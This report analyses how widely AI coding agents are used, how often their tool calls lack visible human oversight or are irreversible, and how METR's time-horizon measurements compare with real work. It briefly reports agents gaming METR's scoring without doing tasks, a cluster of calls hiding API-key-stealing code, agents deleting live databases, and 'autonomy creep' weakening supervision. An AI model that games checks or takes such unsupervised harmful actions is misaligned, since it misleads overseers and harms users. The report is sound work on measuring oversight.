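### How far agents have spread in other workplaces

Coding agents have spread well beyond the AI companies. According to Anthropic, the share of projects with some coding-agent activity on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, more than doubled between late 2025 and mid-2026. However, a project where an agent fixed one error may count the same as one that agents mostly write.

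Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. This is a better measure of how central the tool has become to their jobs than of how much work agents do. If their sessions contained as much waiting as those of Anthropic's own employees, the 20 hours would include only about four hours of agent work. The figure also covers only people who already use a coding agent, and the heaviest users raise the average.

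The number of companies paying for AI was growing slowly while agent use surged. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reports that 50.6% of US businesses in the Ramp AI Index had adopted AI in April 2026, only 0.2 percentage points more than in March. The index tracks spending by more than 50,000 businesses that use Ramp's corporate cards and finance software, so it may not represent firms that manage their money in more traditional ways, and it doesn't separate agents from chat. But Codex's weekly users were doubling every two months at about the same time, so most of the growth in business use probably came from existing customers using AI more heavily, and very little from firms adopting it for the first time.

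That heavier use is concentrated in relatively few companies. OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers each month by output tokens per active user and compares the top 10% with the middle 10%. In January 2026 the top group produced 2.6 times as many tokens per user as the middle group, and by June it produced 8.3 times as many. Ranking customers by tokens per user guarantees some gap, but it doesn't explain why the ratio roughly tripled in five months.

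Among organizations in the middle of the ranking, tokens per user grew only 1.9- to 2.8-fold over the past year, depending on the industry. OpenAI suggests that many of them still use simple chat assistants. Its headline figure, that Codex writes 64% of enterprise output, therefore describes its heaviest customers much better than its typical one. A mid-ranked firm could use ChatGPT heavily and use almost no agents.

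The gap was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3. Professional, scientific and technical services had the highest rate of Codex adoption. Manufacturers used ChatGPT more intensively than firms in any other industry but trailed in Codex use, so a count of AI use that didn't separate the two products would rank them near the top.

People who work outside software development often use agents for technical tasks. Coding and operating computer systems or agents made up nearly 75% of agentic messages in OpenAI's sample of more than 10 million enterprise messages. In design, almost 60% of agentic messages involved coding. In recruiting, sales, policy and communications, between a quarter and a third involved operating computer systems or agents. OpenAI reports that the number of Codex users in recruiting grew 41-fold, and part of that growth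 is recruiters automating their own tools. Writing remained the most common use of ChatGPT.

OpenAI cites limited context, vague goals and a lack of clear tests as reasons for slower progress outside software. An agent can run a program's tests to decide whether to stop or try again, but it has no comparable check for a marketing plan.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

Agent activity can rise much faster than the amount of work companies finish. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At the upper end, that works out to more than twice as much coding activity per release as before.

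Some of that extra activity may be useful. A release can contain more features, better tests or fixes for old errors that nobody had time to address. But downloads would probably have risen more if users had found the additional software much more valuable. Writing code is also only one step in producing software. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, resolve conflicts with other changes and support users. If those steps take as long as before, faster coding mainly leaves more work waiting for them.

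Anthropic's workforce study shows a similar pattern across jobs. Its researchers set each measure of output per employee to 100 in December 2025 and tracked how it changed after that.

| Output per employee at Anthropic, 2026 | Multiple of December 2025 level |
|---|---|
| Code changes saved by engineers (commits) | 5.1 |
| Database queries by data scientists | 3.1 |
| Contracts processed by legal staff | 3.1 |
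| Deals closed by salespeople | 1.7 |
| People hired by recruiters | 1.4 |

The largest increases are in things an agent can produce almost alone, and the smallest are in deals and hires, which need a customer or candidate to agree. Commits are an especially weak measure of finished work, because an agent can split one job into many small changes. Deals may also have risen for reasons unrelated to agents, since Anthropic's revenue was growing very quickly and a stronger model is easier to sell.

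To isolate the effect of agents, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted them with 74 who did not. They dated adoption to the first month with at least five agent sessions and tracked the same people over time, adjusting for changes that affected everyone. The adopters' code output rose sharply. Engineers deleted or reverted agent-written code at the same rate as code the same person had written by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. This makes it less likely that the additional code was simply worse.

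The comparison still can't establish how much of the difference agents caused, because the engineers chose when to adopt them. An engineer about to start a large project had a good reason to try an agent that month and would have written more code anyway. Code may also survive 90 days without being deleted because nobody needed to look at it again.

Companies outside the AI industry describe the same difficulty in turning activity into results. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs and workplaces around AI. Because the sample includes only Anthropic's customers, it can't be used to estimate how common such changes are. The interviews do suggest that output lags behind activity because a company may need months to change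 who reviews an agent's work and who decides what it should do next, even though a developer can start the agent in minutes.

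## How much agent activity is unsupervised or hard to undo?

About 27% of agent actions through Anthropic's API around the start of 2026 had no visible human involvement, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures come from the half of Anthropic's February 2026 study that covers other companies' software. No later similar measurement appears to be public.

Researchers have to look at agents' actions to find out how often they do something consequential or hard to undo. The 14-fold growth in agentic tokens on OpenRouter between February and August 2026 doesn't show whether such actions have become more common, because token use doesn't track an action's consequences. An agent that works alone for three hours summarizing a company's old reports reads millions of tokens but changes very little. One that reads a single complaint and issues a refund may finish in a few seconds, yet the money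 is hard to get back.

### A million tool calls, one at a time

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Claude read each call in context, including the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far, and judged what kind of action it was and how much control people had over it.

| Property of the tool call | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| The agent appeared to have at least one safeguard | 80% |
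| A human appeared to be in the loop in some way | 73% |
| The work was software engineering | nearly 50% |
| The action appeared irreversible | 0.8% |

A safeguard can be a requirement for human approval or a limit on the agent's permissions, and a limit works even when nobody is watching. Since 80% of calls had a safeguard and only 73% had a visible human, at least 7% had a safeguard but no visible human.

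Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means nothing bad happens if the action goes wrong, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it is operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

| Group of similar actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
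|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals API keys inside ordinary-looking features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium metal and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

These examples come from the extremes. The vast majority of calls were low-risk, while autonomy varied widely, and few groups scored high on both.

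Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements. Cryptocurrency trading averages only 2.2 for risk, though a bad trade can lose a lot of money. An average can also obscure rare high-risk calls. For example, 99 calls with a risk of 2 and one with a risk of 10 average 2.08. Anthropic also left out groups with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous use that only a handful of customers had tried would not appear in the results.

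### How far off could the figures be?

The 73% figure probably overstates the share of calls that visibly involved a human. Anthropic checked a set of Claude's labels by hand and found that the "no human" labels were nearly always right, but some of the "human" labels were wrong. For example, an agent that moderates a forum reads messages from people who aren't directing it. If one in ten of the "human" labels were wrong, the share of calls with no human involved would rise from 27% to about 34%.

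So 27% is probably too low an estimate of the share of calls with no visible human. But customers may review an agent's work in their own systems, where Anthropic can't see it, so the share that nobody checked could be higher or lower than 27%.

Tests also distort the figures. Anthropic can't tell whether a trade that Claude orders takes place, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts are security evaluations. Developers have good reason to test an agent on the most dangerous things it could do, so tests probably inflate the risk scores and the irreversible share. Automated tests usually run without a person present, which would also inflate the 27%.

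Counting calls instead of jobs may cause the largest distortion. If a coding agent edits files 199 times and then emails a customer, only 0.5% of its calls are irreversible, but the job as a whole can't be fully undone. If irreversible calls were spread evenly at a rate of 0.8%, about 8% of ten-call jobs would contain at least one. At 84 calls, the average session length in Zhu and colleagues' logs, the share would be about 49%. In practice, irreversible calls are surely less evenly spread, because many coding sessions contain none and an agent that sends reminders makes them constantly. Still, the share of jobs with an irreversible step is probably well above 0.8%.

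All of this describes one company's customers between late 2025 and early 2026. Agents built on other models may have different users and controls.

### Less human involvement in harder tasks

On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Calls on the most complex tasks were therefore about two and a half times as likely to have no visible human involvement (33% against 13%).

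Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who turn off approvals more often in Claude Code. Anthropic can't test the second explanation on the API because it doesn't know how experienced API users are.

Either way, average supervision can fall even if nobody changes how they supervise any given task. Suppose agents do only these two kinds of work. If complex tasks grow from 20% to 80% of calls, the share of all calls with no visible human rises from 17% to 29%. A shift toward harder work would therefore make the early 2026 average out of date.

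### Where "irreversible" begins

Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Other actions are harder to classify, because whether someone can undo them depends on backups, logs and how quickly anyone notices. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to insure companies against agents' mistakes, instead grades actions from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to undo. Editing a file under version control, which keeps every earlier version, scores 0.10. Deleting something that can still be restored scores 0.70, sending an email 0.80, making a payment 0.90 and deleting something permanently 1.00. Companies are meant to adjust these defaults to fit their own systems.

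The choice of cutoff can greatly change the total. The mix of 1,000 calls below is invented, but the scores come from the insurance proposal.

| Action | Score | Calls (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Read or search | 0.00 | 600 |
| Edit a file under version control | 0.10 | 340 |
| Write to a file with no saved versions | 0.60 | 30 |
| Run a reversible system command | 0.65 | 22 |
| Send an email | 0.80 | 7 |
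| Make a payment | 0.90 | 1 |

With a cutoff of 0.80, 0.8% of these calls count as irreversible, the same share that Anthropic found. The share falls to 0.1% with a cutoff of 0.90 and rises to 6% with a cutoff of 0.60, so the choice of cutoff alone can change the reported figure by a factor of 60.

The scale also scores every act of reading as zero, which makes sense for damage to files but not for harm to privacy. If an agent shows a patient's records to the wrong person, the disclosure can't be undone.

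### Evidence from outside Anthropic

The best independent evidence is about the tools that developers give their agents. *How are AI agents used?*, by Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 publicly available tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein used a model to sort them into tools that read data, tools that analyze it, and "action" tools, which change something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

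"Use" here means downloads. A developer who installs a payment tool counts once, whether their agent never runs it or makes 10,000 payments with it. Download records were available for only 3,854 of the 19,388 software packages that contained the tools, and Stein cautions that downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. So the increase shows that more agents can change things, but not how often they do.

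The 65% share for action tools is compatible with the 0.8% share for irreversible actions because editing a file counts as an action and is usually easy to reverse. Stein found that most action tools support medium-stakes work. However, that rating describes the occupation a tool serves and comes from a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer, so it doesn't measure the consequences of a tool's errors.

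Financial transactions are the clearest exception, with fast growth in tools that could do serious damage. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also finds that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as asset transfers. Stein works at the Institute, so the two findings may not be independent.

Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed no more than ten steps before a human stepped in. This supports Anthropic's finding that most agent work has a person involved somewhere. But the average Claude Code prompt leads to about ten actions, so a typical coding request could finish before the limit applied.

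### What small shares add up to

Out of a billion tool calls, 0.8% would be 8 million irreversible actions, and 27% would be 270 million actions with no visible human. OpenRouter's agentic keys used about 19 trillion tokens a day in October 2026. If each request to a model used between 70,000 and 120,000 tokens, roughly the medians in two sets of agent logs, and led to about one tool call, OpenRouter alone carried a billion tool calls every four to six days. Its customers may not supervise their agents the way Anthropic's do, so these percentages may not apply to them.

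Anthropic has not published the share of actions that are both irreversible and taken with no visible human. Multiplying the share that are irreversible (0.8%) by the share with no visible human (27%) gives 0.216%, or about 2.2 million actions in a billion, but this is correct only if irreversible actions are exactly as likely as other actions to lack a human.

| How the two shares overlap | Irreversible calls with no visible human, per billion |
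|---|---|
| A human is involved in every irreversible action | 0 |
| Irreversible actions have the same human involvement as the rest | about 2.2 million |
| No human is involved in any irreversible action | 8 million |

The true number could well be lower or higher than the 2.2 million in the middle row. It would be lower if companies sensibly require approval before an agent makes a payment but not before it opens a file. It would be higher if many of the irreversible actions are messages, which companies often automate so that nobody has to send them. Meeting reminders, which can't be unsent, scored 7.6 for autonomy in Anthropic's sample. Most reminders are harmless, so even an accurate count of unsupervised, irreversible actions wouldn't be a good measure of damage unless it separated reminders from payments.

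Many agents may also make mistakes at the same time. If one irreversible action in 10,000 went badly wrong, eight million actions would produce 800 such mistakes. Many different companies would deal with these one at a time if they were unrelated, but Stein points out that many agents run on the same few models, so a flaw in one update could affect all of them at once. Published incidents already include agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

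### Supervision at Google

People can use agents heavily and still supervise them. According to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of the lab's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development while humans remain involved.

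Human developers also still review AI-written code across Google as a whole, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, which reports that the AI-generated share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by fall 2025 and then to 75%.

The 88% is not comparable with Anthropic's 73%, because a code change is a much larger unit than a tool call. If an engineer describes a change, leaves the agent to make 100 tool calls and then corrects the result, that counts as one change with human involvement but perhaps 100 unsupervised calls. The remaining 12% also understates how independently the agents work, because it is a share of all changes, including those people wrote without AI. The share of AI-written changes with no human steering must be higher. A person may still have reviewed those changes before Google used them.

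### What a person in the loop can catch

A label such as "human in the loop" doesn't show whether the human could have prevented a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people who oversee AI systems tend to trust them more than they should. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that someone who approves hundreds of tool calls may miss the one that matters, and recommends measuring how often reviewers detect problems and how well they intervene. It adds that asking a person only after an agent has done something irreversible notifies them without giving them control.

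Supervision can also weaken without anyone intending it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes "autonomy creep", in which default settings, remembered permissions and fewer prompts gradually widen what an agent may do. A user who clicks "always allow" on a harmless test project may have forgotten it by the time the same agent starts work on a live system. The people harmed are often clients or coworkers who never saw the original request.

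Anthropic argues against rules that require a human to approve every action an agent takes, because they would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a similar view, and considers it impossible to approve each action once agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends matching oversight to an action's risk and reversibility, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable.

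Checking only irreversible calls would take far fewer people. If a person needed 30 seconds to check a call, checking a billion would take about 8.3 million hours, or more than 4,000 people working full time for a year. Checking only the 8 million irreversible ones would take about 67,000 hours, or 33 people. With the broader cutoff in the invented example, where 6% of calls count as irreversible, it would take 250 people. This reduction depends on software that can recognize an irreversible action before the agent takes it, and whether a delete command can be undone may depend on whether the system has backups.

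## How do the tasks agents can complete compare with the tasks they are given?

Recent AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish software tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a report on METR's November 2026 tests. People usually ask for much less. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds early that year. Anthropic calls this kind of gap a deployment overhang.

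Some of the gap between what agents can do and what they are given is probably real, especially for work that software can check. But the usual comparison exaggerates the gap because it compares hours of human work with minutes of machine time, and well-defined test problems with ordinary jobs.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon to express a model's abilities in human terms. METR gives people and models the same tasks. From January 2026, its suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the longer tasks, described by the newsletter Understanding AI, involves writing custom code for graphics chips without breaking any of a program's existing features. It takes programmers about eight hours.

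METR first times people on each task. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and earn extra for speed or success. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the original paper, people failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of tasks had no usable times, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

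METR then runs the model as an agent on each task six times, and a program scores the results. Agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, so reviewers check suspicious runs and correct the scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that links the length of a task to the model's chance of success:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of task length lowers the left-hand side by *b*. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which *p* is 0.5 and 0.8.

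METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, imply a 66% chance of success on a four-hour task. METR estimated a 50% chance of success on tasks of 14.5 hours and an 80% chance on tasks of 63 minutes. The longer time is about 13.8 times the shorter one, or 3.79 doublings. The log-odds of success are 0 at 50% and 1.386 at 80%, so *b*, the drop in log-odds per doubling of task length, is 1.386 / 3.79, or about 0.366. A four-hour task is 1.86 doublings shorter than a 14.5-hour one, so its log-odds are 0.366 × 1.86, or 0.68, which gives the 66% chance.

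| Time a person needs | Success predicted from the first Opus 4.6 figures |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 63 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 8 hours | 58% |
| 14.5 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 37% |

The predicted success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. A 40-hour task is 38 times as long as a 63-minute one, but the predicted rate falls by only about half, so a small difference in success rates can produce a very large difference in horizons.

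In March 2026, METR corrected an error in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours and slightly raised the 80% horizon. The correction barely changes the predicted success rate on a four-hour task, which is 65% if the 50% horizon is 12 hours and the 80% horizon stays at 63 minutes.

An agent with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the mixed group. Someone who has learned which tasks the agent can do reliably could get a success rate much higher than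 50% by choosing those tasks.

### How fast the horizon is growing

METR revised its estimates in January 2026 after enlarging the test suite from 170 tasks to 228. The doubling time over the whole period stayed the same, but the recent trend became steeper.

| Models included | Doubling time, older suite | Doubling time, January 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| All, from 2019 | 196 days (interval 162–223) | 196 days |
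| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

At 196 days per doubling, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year, and at 131 days it grows about sevenfold. METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the revised figure for the whole period reuses older estimates for them. Some of the faster growth since 2023 comes from the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the earlier ones, so the new trend measures something slightly different.

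By then, few of the test tasks were still beyond the best models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model completes nearly everything in the suite, the tests cannot show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200.

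METR has since added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This falls between the January estimates for models from 2023 onward and from 2024 onward.

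Models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. A model with a work-week horizon in software may still be unreliable at a much shorter job that calls for judgment.

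### How far to trust the numbers

The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The software that runs the tests can also affect the estimate. On the same older tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes in one system and 164 in another, though the two intervals overlap heavily.

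*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With the slope from the first Opus 4.6 figures, that shift would change a predicted success rate of 50% to 61% or 39%.

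METR may also understate horizons by leaving out people who failed. If five programmers attempt a task and only the two fastest finish, the task looks shorter than it is for a typical programmer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out this exclusion, and ErnestScribbler finds that allowing for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated growth rate could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, because those tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data.

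Tasks that take people longer are also not always harder for models. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for 26 models, and found that difficulty hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

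Leading models crossed most of this flat range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour. This could have made progress since 2023 look faster than it was, but it cannot explain a doubling time of 3.6 months in late 2026, when horizons were far above 30 minutes.

### The case for a deployment overhang

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person four hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code and API use contrasts METR's estimate with the length of Claude Code turns, only one in a thousand of which lasted longer than about 42 minutes. METR's figure is almost seven times as long.

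Anthropic acknowledged that the two numbers are not directly comparable. METR's measures how long a task would take a human, while Anthropic's measures how long Claude runs. In ordinary use, Claude also stops to ask questions and people interrupt it, which doesn't happen in METR's tests. Anthropic still concluded that together the evidence suggests an overhang, meaning that Claude can work more autonomously than it does in practice.

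The ratio has probably changed a great deal since then, but nobody can calculate it from public data. Dividing a 40-hour work week by 42 minutes gives 57, but this compares a model from late 2026 with turns from the start of the year.

### Human hours and machine minutes

Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully, according to METR. They write code more quickly, look fewer things up and often get a program right in one attempt. So an agent may do several hours' worth of human work in a 42-minute turn.

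| Agent's speed compared with a person | Human work in a 42-minute turn |
|---|---|
| Same speed | 0.7 hours |
| 3 times as fast | 2.1 hours |
| 5 times as fast | 3.5 hours |
| 7 times as fast | 4.9 hours |

If agents worked seven times as fast as humans, the longest turns would match the horizon of Opus 4.5. Their actual speed is hard to estimate because METR does not publish running times, which vary with the provider and the setup. Turns in Claude Code also include time the agent spends waiting. The horizon is measured in human working time and turns in agent running time, which probably explains much of the sevenfold gap, though perhaps not all of it.

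This calculation concerns one turn in a thousand. At seven times human speed, the median turn of 45 seconds would contain about five minutes of human work. That is far below the horizon, but it is weak evidence that people are holding agents back, because most tasks people want done are short, such as renaming a variable. To measure an overhang, a study would have to count the long tasks that people kept for themselves or broke into smaller pieces. Logs of turn length don't identify these tasks.

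Splitting a task can also hide how much work an agent does. A programmer might give an agent a five-hour task in ten half-hour pieces and check the result of each. The agent would complete the whole task, but no single turn would reach the horizon. This would be a real overhang if the agent could have done the same work without the nine stops in between. But if the programmer corrected its course at several of them, the stops were necessary.

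### Test tasks are cleaner than real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and clear success criteria that a computer can check. Most jobs have neither, and they involve other people, changing goals and unwritten knowledge. METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks. It later found that their performance fell substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

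The human times also come from people who were new to the task, whom METR compares to new hires or freelance contractors. A programmer who knows a project well may need one hour for a change that takes a contractor three. An agent with a three-hour horizon would then have a 50% chance of completing that change, which would save the programmer only one hour.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people widely share METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading because an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do all jobs, or even a day of an experienced employee's usual work.

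Inside OpenAI, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running finished models. The figures come from the November installment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how coding agents speed up the company's own research.

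The first Opus 4.6 figures imply success rates of 66% to 74% on METR tasks of that length. OpenAI's agents were working months later, but they finished fewer than half of the real tasks unaided. The comparison assumes that OpenAI and METR estimate human time in a similar way. Researchers may also give agents harder work than METR does, and an agent that needed one correction would count as a failure here even if it saved someone hours of work.

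In the September installment, OpenAI wrote that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two findings are compatible if agents complete some tasks that would take a person several days but fail at many short ones. GPT-5's results in METR's tests would suggest this pattern, since a model can reliably complete one task and consistently fail at another of the same length.

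*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success. It estimates that METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-style figures are Naam's conversions from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than METR's own measurements. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

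A 33-fold gap, or about five doublings, also lowers success rates less than its size suggests, because the curve is so shallow. With the slope calculated for Opus 4.6, tasks that a model completes 80% of the time in METR's tests would have a success rate of about 39% at OpenAI. That difference is still serious for anyone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* offers a possible reason. It finds that the speed-up in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and error on a huge number of problems.

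All of this weakens the case for an overhang. If agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks people give them, users who stick to short tasks may be judging the agents' abilities accurately.

### When is a 50% chance good enough?

Whether a 50% success rate is high enough for a job depends mainly on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task would take a person *T* hours, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and checking takes *c* hours. If the agent fails, the person does the task from scratch. Delegating then saves *pT* − *c* hours on average. For a four-hour task with a 66% chance of success and an hour of checking, the saving is about 1.6 hours.

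When an agent has a 50% success rate, delegating a task saves time as long as checking the result takes less than half as long as doing the work. Running a program's existing tests takes minutes, so delegating can be worthwhile even with a poor chance of success. Checking a legal argument may take nearly as long as writing one, in which case even an 80% chance of success saves little time.

The calculation assumes that the person catches every failure and that a failed attempt does no harm. Both assumptions are risky when an agent can send messages or make payments. Someone who leaves an agent to work alone on such tasks may want at least a 99% chance of success. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because a reliable estimate would require many more very short tasks. If the curve for Opus 4.6 held that far, its 99% horizon would be about nine seconds. That figure is too far outside the main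 range of the data to take literally, but it shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

Agents do tend to become more reliable at tasks of a given length over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of completing an hour-long task in early 2025, and Opus 4.6 had about an 80% chance a year later. METR says its 50% and 80% horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 50% and 80% of the time, have followed very similar trends. However, a commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that the two have recently diverged. If that continues, the 50% horizon will increasingly overstate growth in the work people can hand over without close supervision.

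### The limits of human attention

Even if agents could do much longer tasks, somebody would often have to check the results. Suppose an agent takes one hour to do a task that would take a person five, and each result takes 30 minutes to check. Someone who did nothing else could check 16 results in an eight-hour day. Two agents would produce that many, so a third would only add to the queue of unchecked results.

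Now suppose the horizon doubles and the person switches to ten-hour tasks. Each run lasts two hours instead of one. If checking also takes twice as long, two agents still fill the person's day. The person steps in half as often, but the agents complete the same total amount of work. A longer horizon increases that total only if checking time grows more slowly than task length, for example because better tests automate more of the checking.

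This may partly explain why agents at Anthropic spend most of their session time waiting for a person. Models in such a workplace have unused capacity, but trusting them more would not be enough to use it. The company would also have to check results faster or accept more unchecked work.

### What remains of the claim

The best evidence for an overhang comes from comparing people who use similar models. After Anthropic's adjustments, experts in Claude Code got about 41% more actions from each prompt than novices did, so novices could probably delegate somewhat more if they learned to describe their tasks better. This suggests an overhang of tens of percent for many users, much less than the factor of seven implied by comparing horizons with turn lengths.

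The overhang may be much larger for work that resembles METR's tests. The Codex agent that ran for 42 hours had a detailed plan and extensive tests, and most of METR's tasks also provide both in some form. A developer who approves every edit on such a project is probably supervising the agent more than necessary. Outside such projects, the overhang is harder to identify, because people may be right to expect an agent to fail.

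Researchers could measure this directly by randomly assigning real tasks to agents with either frequent human checks or none until the end, then comparing the quality of the results and the total human time. METR's trials of how much AI speeds up programmers suggest that such a study would be difficult. Some programmers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to help with them, and many now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to measure.

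### What a longer horizon predicts

When an agent's horizon doubles, people can give it tasks twice as long with the same chance of success, as long as the slope of the curve stays the same. If they keep giving it tasks of the same length, it will fail less often. With the slope for Opus 4.6, one doubling would raise the success rate on a four-hour task from 66% to 74%. Only giving the agent longer tasks would tend to lengthen its runs.

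Each pattern appears in the brief period with data on both measures. Between October 2025 and early January 2026, the longest Claude Code turns grew at a rate that would double their length in less than four months, close to the pace of METR's trend. They then became slightly shorter, even though Opus 4.6, released in February, had more than twice the horizon of its predecessor. Most of the turns in this later period came before the release, so they show little about how people used the new model, but they do show that turn lengths can change independently of what the best model can do.

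An agent can run for longer than its horizon. METR counts a task as long only if it is hard to split into independent pieces, so 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An agent with a one-hour horizon could run for days by working through them one after another. Translating thousands of files or checking a website every ten minutes is similarly undemanding for a model. The length of the longest runs may therefore depend more on how repetitive the work is than on how difficult a task the agent can complete.

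Faster models and parallel subagents, by contrast, shorten runs. If the horizon doubles and the model also works twice as fast, a task at the limit of its ability takes the same time as before.

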